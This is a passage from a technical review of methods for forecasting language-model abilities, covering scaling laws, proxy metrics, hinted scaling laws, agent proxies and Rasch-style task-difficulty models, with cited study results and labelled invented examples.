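All of these methods begin with a loss law, which developers would like to fit using models that take as little compute as possible to train. Earlier researchers had found that laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue in the 2026 study that the cause was poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as learning rate and batch size. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million.

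Trying 4 or 16 random settings per model size revealed no usable law. Trying 64 revealed a law that extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate one. A loss law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, and small models rarely get close to theirs with random settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. With so few tries, small models will often look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the fitted curve. Running many more tries is practical because small models need so little compute: one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

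Even with good tuning, forecasts far beyond the data were poor. When the team fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out. The main cause was the estimate of E, the loss that remains for an ideal predictor. For a very large model, the other two terms are small and E makes up most of the forecast, but small models are so far from E that their losses barely constrain it.

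This affected a practical comparison between two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. When each design had its own E, the fitted curves implied that the design that did worse in the experiments would do better at large enough sizes. When both shared one E, the curves implied that it would always do worse. Both versions predicted the loss of the largest model in the experiment about equally well, so the results didn't show which forecast was right. An error in the predicted loss also carries over into any accuracy forecast based on it.

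### Choosing the text to measure loss on

If ordinary validation loss stops tracking ability when the training data change, a developer could look for text on which the loss still tracks it. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds such text from existing benchmarks. A language model extracts the concepts and patterns of reasoning behind the benchmark questions, and a search tool finds related passages in a large web collection. Another model removes the irrelevant passages, and a language model rewrites the rest as new explanations, questions and solutions. The aim is to measure the knowledge a benchmark requires without copying its format.

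The researchers did this for 16 benchmarks in six areas, including mathematics, coding and reasoning, and produced about 86,000 texts. For each area they fitted an S-shaped curve from loss on the new texts to the average benchmark score. The mean squared error was 0.0015, which means the curves typically missed by about 4 points. They also trained three models with different architectures and data. The models did not fall on a common curve when ability was plotted against ordinary validation loss, but they came much closer with SuperValid loss. When the researchers switched the training data partway through a run, the relationship between ordinary loss and ability changed abruptly, while the relationship between SuperValid loss and ability stayed much the same.

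This method addresses changing data more directly than the others do, but the evidence so far mostly concerns fit. The 4-point figure measures how closely a curve matches the models it was fitted to, which is an easier test than predicting a model that does not exist yet. The figure is also for averages over two or three benchmarks, and the 17-task average shows how much an average can hide. Because the texts start from the same benchmarks' questions, the results do not show how well the method would predict a task that has no benchmark.

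## Can an ability be forecast while every model still fails at it?

Extending a trend requires small models that already score above chance, and before an ability emerges there are none. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Qwen2.5, an openly released family, on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but the model scored 12%. A curve that turns upward soon fits two scores near zero about as well as one that turns upward much later.

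A score of zero also hides differences between models, because a short test is rarely enough to distinguish a 0.1% chance of success from a one-in-a-million chance. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to distinguish between failing models.

### Sampling until an answer passes

One option is to keep sampling answers until the model succeeds, as in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Sampling stops once r answers to a question pass, where r is 1 or 2. The estimated chance of success is r/K, where K is the number of answers sampled. With r = 1, a first correct answer on the 20,000th try gives an estimate of 0.005%. If a question is far too hard for the model, sampling stops at 100,000 tries.

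They derive the curve to extend from the loss law. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, N, and would reach zero in an ideal model. Adding up these losses and converting them to a probability gives

P(success) = e^(−c/N^α)

Taking logarithms twice turns this into ln(−ln P) = ln c − α × ln N, which is a straight line when plotted against ln N. A forecaster can fit the line to results from small models and extend it to larger ones.

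Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They predicted the performance of the largest model in each series from that of the smaller ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the fitted success rate for the code-only series was e^(−3.54/N^0.29), with N in billions of parameters. This gives 6.4% for the largest model and 0.006% for the smallest, or about one success in 18,000 tries, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

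They made each forecast in two ways, using one curve for the whole test and a separate curve for each question. Separate curves can account for differences between easy questions, which small models already solve, and hard ones, where success rates have barely risen. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, they estimated the chance of success from the model's loss on the reference answer.

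| Test and training text | Single curve | Curve per question | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 6.55% | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 5.19% | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.377% | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.238% | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the top row. On Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a string of emoji represents, the same method was off by 19% of the true value. The forecasts are also short, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.6 times as much compute.

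The rarer success is, the more samples the method needs. At a success rate of 0.001%, a model needs 100,000 tries on average to get one question right, or ten million for a test of 100 questions. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the sampling cap. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which hides any small improvement.

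On the other five tasks, success grew faster than the straight line predicts, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. Errors that accumulate over several steps can't explain this, because Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the law, growth slows down once the easy steps have improved and the hardest one limits overall success. They suggest that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fitted better, but it had more adjustable constants, and they call their own test of the idea superficial. If they are right, even a very precise measurement of small models may describe a mechanism that larger models no longer rely on.

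### Related tasks and worked solutions

Measuring something that small models can already do takes less compute. In *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for easier "proxy" tasks that could predict scores on T-eval, a test of whether a model can use software tools. They started with 42 candidates and checked how closely each one's ranking of 17 released models matched T-eval's.

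They also checked whether small models' scores on each candidate proxy reflected the training data or just chance. They trained three models on the same text with different random seeds and five on different collections of text, then divided the variance of the second group's scores by the variance of the first group's. A high ratio means the training data affects the score more than chance does. They used these ratios to weight the proxies, but not all of the ratios can be reproduced from the published scores. For CMNLI, a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another, the published scores give a ratio of about 67, but the paper reports 2.9.

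The final forecast is a weighted average of six proxy scores. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five larger models, which they scored on the proxies during pretraining and on T-eval after fine-tuning. The forecast misordered one of the ten pairs of models, and the two models in that pair were only 0.4 points apart on T-eval. Perplexity, a measure based on loss, misordered four pairs. But two other ways of choosing and scoring the proxies misordered two and four pairs, so with only five models, the forecast's advantage over perplexity could be partly luck.

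In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) keep the original task but give the model a stronger model's solution to read, rather than asking it to solve the task, and record its prediction at every token. A model that can't find the solution may still predict many of the right steps when given the earlier ones. The measurements include how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain those predictions are. Combining ten measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

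They used these to rank 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. For each forecast, they chose the combination of metrics using four of the tests and applied it to the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship. For loss on general web text, it was 0.36. In a separate experiment on 25 collections of training text, the best metric identified the better of two collections over 85% of the time, using models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Scoring small models on the benchmarks themselves took roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy.

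Patel and colleagues also forecast scores late in a single training run from saved copies of the model with an eighteenth as much training. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the proxy's average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute. But the proxy was the best predictor on only five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exact. They did not try this on the hard reasoning tests, where early copies would be most likely to score near zero.

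A developer needs only a ranking to choose between two training recipes. Forecasting an actual score requires converting the proxy into accuracy, and that conversion needs examples of success. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed this with Delphi, an openly released series of models that differ mainly in scale. They predicted each larger model's loss on worked solutions to the GSM8K word problems, then converted it into accuracy. When they fitted both curves to the small models alone, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven outside models that were already better than the target model corrected the conversion curve, but small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in accuracy. A developer training the strongest model yet would have no such outside models.

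### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues change the models instead of the measurement. A model that fails a task with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on hundreds of them. They describe accuracy on a task as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is its score when it is guessing. Accuracy stays flat until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. Fine-tuning moves the threshold according to

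E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. More examples raise E, so weaker models, which have a higher loss, can cross it.

With the invented values k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8, the threshold is 2.30 with 5,000 examples, 2.11 with 500 and 1.84 with five. A model with a loss of 2.0 therefore scores above chance after fine-tuning on 500 examples, but not with five in its prompt. A forecaster whose best model is this one can still fine-tune it and weaker models in the same family on various amounts of data, measure how the threshold moves, and extrapolate to five examples. Snell and colleagues fitted all the constants together and gave the most weight to the smallest fine-tuning sets, which are closest to the case they wanted to predict.

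They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law to saved copies of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance, and used the larger two to find the true threshold. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, as in this report).

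They then withheld the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. These ratios are for the earliest successful forecasts. On GSM8K, a later forecast that used more data fell just outside the 0.1-nat limit. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's reported forecasts for GPT-4, which spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute but covered tasks that smaller models could already do.

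The method can also compare training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on different text from the first. The law correctly predicted, from the 3-billion-parameter models alone, that the second version would pass the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same text.

Their most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. After fine-tuning the three open Llama 2 models, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, and newer models that solve such problems can't confirm or refute it, because the forecast assumes Llama 2's training recipe. An error of 0.1 nats in loss could also shift the predicted size substantially, since only 0.15 nats separated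 70 billion from 325 billion parameters on Llama 2's loss curve.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that more pretraining would have brought about, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent, and that models with a different architecture may not follow the same law.

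### Giving the model part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier in small steps without changing the models. They help the models in three ways, and the hint level, H, sets how much help a model gets. H = 0 is the original test.

Truncation puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, so H = 0.3 shows the first 30% and the model has to finish it. Masking hides randomly chosen words throughout the solution, and H = 0.3 leaves 30% of the words visible. Both methods leave out the final answer, since a model could otherwise just copy it.

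Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. At every step, the method adds the two models' logits:

mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose the model scores "12" 2 points higher than "15", and the teacher scores "15" 4 points higher than "12". At H = 0.25, the mixture still scores "12" higher, by 1 point. At H = 0.5 the two tokens tie, and at H = 1 the mixture scores "15" higher by 2. As H grows, the result approaches the teacher's answer.

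Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K below 10^22 operations of training compute. But every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7% when half the words of a solution were visible. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint level, so the hinted scores helped indicate which failing models were closer to success.

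### A law in both compute and hints

More help and more compute had similar effects on accuracy, so van Adrichem and colleagues put both into one formula:

accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low) × sigmoid(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters when they compare released models. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The floor allows for scores that stay flat before an ability appears, and the S-shaped curve runs between "low" and "high". They fit the six constants to small models at all hint levels, then set H to zero and C to the larger model's scale.

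An example with invented coefficients, a floor and low of 0 and a high of 1, shows how this works:

accuracy = sigmoid(2C + 10H − 46)

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (C = 19) | 0.03% | 5% |
| 10^20 (C = 20) | 0.2% | 27% |
| 10^23 (C = 23) | 50% | 99% |

A forecaster who has only the two smaller models and a test of 250 questions will see scores of about zero in the "no hint" column. In the other column, the rise from 5% to 27% shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Varying the hint for one model shows the effect of the hint, and here raising H by 0.2 has the same effect as ten times the compute. Making up for the removal of a 0.5 hint from the 10^20 model would therefore take 2.5 tenfold increases in compute. From these two rates, the forecaster can calculate the 50% without having seen any model succeed unaided.

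The calculation assumes that the exchange rate is the same at every scale, so the forecast will be wrong if hints help very small models less than larger ones. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high. Averaging the two worked well, but partly because their errors had opposite signs. Logit mixing came closer to a constant rate and helped the weakest models more. Under truncation, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12%, even when shown the whole solution except the answer.

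### How well the hinted forecasts did

The longest forecast used logit mixing, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and the worked solutions in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations and forecast GSM8K accuracy at 10^23, a thousand times more. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores missed by 13 points, and by 12 even after they added models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

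They repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points, and the largest, 6.6 points, came from the set that used the least compute. These forecasts used several training runs with different random seeds at most scales. With only one run at each scale, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The target model was trained only once, so the experiment does not show how much chance affected its score.

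Hinted laws had a median error of 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard curve, across Delphi and four families of released models on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert-level questions). The average of masking and truncation beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 case, the average missed by 3 points and the standard curve by 88. The main comparisons leave out families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. This keeps the focus on abilities that appear partway through a family, but it also selects cases for which the standard curve is poorly suited.

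Using hints also takes far fewer answers than sampling until the model succeeds. The logit-mixing experiment used just under 1,000 answers per question from each trained model, compared with up to 100,000 for repeated sampling. Van Adrichem and colleagues also treated pass@k as a kind of hint, with each doubling of k raising H by one. This method generally improved on the standard curve but did worse than the average of masking and truncation.

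The method can also rank failing models. Among seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, ranking by one hinted answer per question worked about as well as ranking by five unhinted answers. The right ranking is less clear on Humanity's Last Exam. The order by average accuracy agreed fairly well with the order by pass@5 but hardly at all with the order by pass@50, so which of two failing models is better can depend on how many tries each gets.

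### What a useful hint must do

Making a test easier with hints improves a forecast only if better models can do more with the hints. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave the model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise let it try unaided. A model with unhinted accuracy a then has an accuracy of H + (1 − H) × a. Every model with a = 0 therefore scores exactly H, however close it is to solving the problem. The researchers prove that no forecast from these scores can beat the best one from the unhinted scores.

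Logit mixing failed this requirement on Qwen2.5, where smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at the same hint level. Small models tended to favor their top tokens less strongly, so the same amount of the teacher's logits changed their answers more often. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the scale of each model's own logits mostly corrected the order and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

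Masking and truncation need a correct, readable solution to every problem, which will be harder to get as tests become more difficult. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the model. Most of the evidence for long forecasts comes from Delphi, the only true scaling ladder in the study. The released families differ in training as well as size, so it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the law or from the models. The standard curve is a weak baseline, because it has only two constants and uses only the unhinted scores. The loss-based forecast on Delphi is a stronger one. All the problems had a single final answer, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not test tasks in which an agent takes many actions.

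### Coding agents

Agent tasks are especially hard for base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training. To fix a bug in a software project, an agent must open files, edit them and run tests by issuing commands in a fixed format. A base model usually gets the format wrong, so it scores near zero regardless of its coding ability.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, avoid this problem by starting the base model near the end of a task. They take a successful run by a strong agent and rerun the project's tests after each code change to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests pass. They then give the base model the record of everything before that step and measure three things: the probability it gives to the successful edit, whether it can pick that edit out from failed ones, and whether any of K attempts of its own makes the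 tests pass.

They applied these measures to ten base models and compared the rankings with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With runs from DeepSWE, a different benchmark, the rank correlations were 0.964 for the probability of the edit, 0.867 for picking out the edit and 0.951 for the model's own attempts. For ten models, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the correct order would give a correlation of 0.964. The correlation for HumanEval, which tests short programs, was −0.394, so base models that did better on it tended to become worse agents.

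Different companies had post-trained the ten models, which could explain some of the differences between agents. To check this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models identically. The resulting agents solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the tasks, and all three measures ranked them in that order when the runs came from a third benchmark. But one of those rankings was based on multiple-choice scores of only 33.4%, 34.4% and 36.2%, and guessing would be expected to score 25%. Some of the measures agreed less well when the runs came from other sources.

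These results can help a developer choose which base model to post-train, but they do not predict an agent's score or the scale at which a larger model would succeed. The record before the decisive step amounts to a single, very generous hint. A hinted law for agents would need several levels of hint, for example by having the agent take over after a quarter, a half or three-quarters of a successful run. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying partial runs this way but have not tested it.

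## Can we tell which individual tasks a new model will solve?

Most of the forecasts so far predicted a model's average score on a benchmark, but not which tasks it would solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Using that average to predict single problems would give an easy problem the same chance of being solved as a very hard one. To predict single tasks, a forecaster needs to know both how hard each task is and how able the model is.

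### The Rasch model

The Rasch model comes from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the solver's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, β:

P(success) = sigmoid(θ − β)

This is the same S-shaped function as in the hinted scaling law. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving the task is 50%. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, and an ability two units below it gives 12%. The model also implies that if task A is harder than task B for one language model, it is harder for every other.

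Researchers can't measure a model's ability θ or a task's difficulty β directly, so they start with a table of which models solved which tasks and use an algorithm to find the values that best fit it. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. The table can have many gaps, because researchers can estimate a model's ability from the tasks it has tried and use that estimate to predict its results on the others.

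A newly written task has no results from which to estimate its difficulty. The difficulty of a task that every model has failed is almost as hard to estimate, because the failures set only a lower limit. These tasks matter most for forecasting new abilities.

### Filling gaps in a table of results

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied how well past results predict missing ones. They collected 56,143 BIG-bench scores, covering 51 models from six families and 313 tasks. They trained a small neural network, rather than a Rasch model, to predict each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. When they withheld scores at random, the network explained more than 95% of the variance in them, with a typical error below 5 points out of 100.

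That test was easy because the network could often predict a model's score with two examples in the prompt from the same model's scores on the same task with one and three. In a harder version, Ye and colleagues withheld all the scores of certain model families on certain tasks, so the network had seen those families only on other tasks and those tasks only with other families. It explained 86% of the variance in the withheld scores.

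Tasks with emergent abilities were nearly as predictable as the rest in the random test. One of the most predictable was a modified arithmetic task whose scores are known to jump. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data included the jump in other models, or in the same model with a different number of examples. When they withheld all of a model family's scores on a task, the network sometimes predicted jumps that did not happen. The network identified each task only by a label, so it could not make predictions for a task on which no model had been tested.

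### Difficulty from the text of a task

Later researchers replaced the label with a description of the task. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They first fitted a Rasch model to public results from four benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of every task that agents had tried. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts those difficulties from the text of the tasks.

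They turned the text into numbers in two ways. One was an embedding, a list of numbers that an open language model produces as it reads the text. The other was a set of 15 rubric scores that a language model gave each task, covering points such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy the work is to check. The formula predicts a new task's difficulty, which they subtracted from an agent's known ability to get its chance of success.

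They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. In this table, the middle column uses embeddings and rubric scores together. The last column shows the AUC of a Rasch model fitted to the same results it predicts.

| Tasks to predict | Average success rate only | Difficulty from text | Difficulty from the results themselves |
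|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks in GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

In the last two rows, the formula had seen no tasks from the benchmark. Rubric scores alone did slightly better there, at 0.696 and 0.743. In every row, the text closes 30% to 54% of the gap between the average success rate and the fully informed Rasch model.

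The text included the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution. With the problem statement alone, the AUC from rubric scores on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.845 to 0.786. Leaving out just the reference solution made little difference there, but on GSO it lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728, barely above the 0.718 from average success rates. A forecaster would have no reference solution for problems that nobody has solved.

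### Difficulty without running agents

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) argue that AUC can be high even when estimates of task difficulty are poor. AUC compares attempts that may differ in both the agent and the task, so a predictor can score well just by identifying strong agents. In their data, which cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, even though this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Ge and colleagues guard against this problem by comparing their results with average success rates, but that comparison means that an AUC of 0.79 is a modest result.

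The Rasch model itself had an AUC of 0.937 on these data, but this was measured only on pairs of agents and tasks whose results were used to fit it. To test predictions for new tasks, Krsteski and Meyer put all the benchmarks on a common scale, ranked the tasks by predicted difficulty, and compared this ranking with the one from the agents' results.

In their method, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a task and writes out its reasoning. Five small models then read the reasoning, and the researchers calculate each one's entropy at every token. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They combine these entropies with embeddings and simple facts about the task, such as the structure of its description. They estimate that for 100 tasks, this takes a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run ten agents on each.

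The rank correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it did not. Description length alone gave correlations of 0.086 and 0.101, respectively. In a related comparison, the method put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time if it had trained on that benchmark and 60% if it hadn't, while chance would give 50%. The method could help a benchmark designer sort a large pool of draft tasks, but it is far too imprecise to predict whether an agent will solve a particular one.

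Individual tasks are hard to predict partly because a task's fitted difficulty reflects anything that makes agents fail. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had discussed in an audit of the benchmark. One, whose description lacked information needed to solve it, was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other, which models had probably seen in training, was 0.56 standard deviations easier. These cases were hand-picked, so they only illustrate how a task can be much harder or easier than its text suggests.

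### Difficulty as human time

People can often judge how long a task would take them, which makes human time a natural measure of difficulty. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined how closely the two are related. They used a version of the Rasch model with an extra constant for each task:

P(success) = sigmoid(a × (θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty, and a larger a means the chance of success rises more steeply with ability. They fitted this to results from several benchmarks, including 170 tasks for which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had recorded how long skilled people take. On those tasks, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the fitted line explained 81% of the variance. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder would take about 11.5 times as long.

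They then used the line to estimate human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse when they estimated the times from the task descriptions.

BRIDGE uses models' results on a task to estimate how long the task would take a human, so models must have tried the task first. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for them would have been unreliable. A forecaster could reverse the method by asking an expert how long a new task would take a human and converting the answer to a difficulty, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

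How well that would work depends on how far the straight line holds. METR's tasks range from single actions on a computer to research engineering, and such a wide range of times makes a high explained variance easier to get. An explained variance of 81% corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, but when Krsteski and Meyer compared their own difficulty estimates with human times on 1,676 tasks, the rank correlation was only 0.42, or 0.46 on benchmarks they had left out of the fit. Converting difficulty to human time also gives each model a time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and forecasters can extrapolate the trend in time horizons.

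### Models without results

Predicting which tasks a new model will solve requires an estimate of its ability, just as predicting results on a new task requires an estimate of the task's difficulty. Ge and colleagues modeled an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, which let them predict results for untested combinations of the two. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predictions from each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a Rasch model fitted to all the results. But every language model in the test already had results with some other scaffold, and the method cannot make predictions for a wholly new language model.

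Once a model exists, a short test can estimate its ability. Ge and colleagues chose each test task so that the predicted chance of success was close to 50%, because the results of such tasks are the most informative about ability. Before the agent had tried any tasks, adding the two known abilities gave estimates for 30 new combinations that were off by 0.79 units on average. An error of that size would turn a true 50% chance into a prediction of 69% or 31%. Without that starting estimate, and with tasks chosen at random, the test needed about 10 tasks to get as close. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer made much difference.

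Before a model exists, its ability has to be estimated from a trend, such as a scaling law in training compute or an observational law that pools public models. Any error in that estimate shifts the predictions for every task in the same direction, in addition to the errors in estimating each task's difficulty. Ge and colleagues, Krsteski and Meyer, and Liu and colleagues did not test predictions for an unseen model on unseen tasks, which a forecast of newly solved tasks requires.

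### Demand profiles

All these methods sum up a task's difficulty in one number and a model's ability in another. Zhou and colleagues instead use 18 numbers for each, one per scale. Eleven scales measure cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five measure kinds of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. A task that requires getting ten easy additions right rates higher on the amount of work than a single addition does, but not on quantitative reasoning. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by chance.

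Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, based only on questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, estimated from 3,785 questions. Adding harder questions to the test would lower its average score but leave its ability about the same. Unlike a Rasch ability, this figure also does not depend on which other models took the test.

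To predict whether a model will solve a task, one compares their profiles scale by scale. In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2, while the task's demand is 4. Averaging each profile wrongly suggests success, since the model's average is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25.

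To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, which takes a task's ratings as input. They report that these predictors did better than ones based on embeddings or on fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. A forecaster can rate a new task without running the model on it, but training the predictor requires the model's answers to questions that have already been rated. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of questions, which would reduce the number the model has to answer.

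### Evidence for more than one ability

If a single ability explained nearly all the differences between models, the extra scales would add little to a forecast. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,040 planning questions of eight types. The models came from three open families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, and had up to 27 billion parameters. They answered directly, with a chain of thought, or as agents that kept notes in files.

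They compared a one-ability model with two versions of a two-ability model. In the first version, the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. In the second, a solver needs both:

P(success) = sigmoid(θ₁ − b₁) × sigmoid(θ₂ − b₂)

The second version fitted best, even after a penalty for having twice as many constants as the one-ability model. It correctly predicted 86.1% of withheld answers, slightly more than the 84.7% for both the one-ability model and the version in which abilities add up. Versions with three or four abilities predicted withheld answers very slightly better still, so the evidence that one ability fits less well is stronger than the evidence for any exact number.

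The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, is answering questions about single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what state it leads to. The second, structural enumeration, is answering questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with a chain of thought, while structural enumeration barely changed.

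Huang and colleagues also helped Qwen3.5-27B with the second ability, structural enumeration, by including a complete list of the reachable states in the prompt. On questions about which states are reachable, the model got 70.0% right with the list, compared with 56.9% with a chain of thought. Across the planning questions, the list raised the model's estimated ability at structural enumeration but not at operational reasoning, which supports treating the two as separate. The researchers did not test the largest proprietary models, so structural enumeration may improve at scales beyond those they studied.

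### Predictions for an uneven model

An example with invented numbers shows how a second ability can spoil a forecast. Task A has difficulties of 1 on the first ability and −3 on the second, and task B has them the other way round. An older model has an ability of 0 on both. A new model has improved to 3 on the first and is still at 0 on the second. The two-ability formula gives these chances of success:

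| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 26% | 26% |
| New model | 84% | 27% |

A Rasch model fitted to older models like this one would treat the tasks as equally hard. If it then estimated the new model's ability from its average success on such tasks, it would predict about 55% for each. That would be right on average, but far off for each task. Testing the new model on more tasks like A and B would not help as long as the formula used only one ability score per model.

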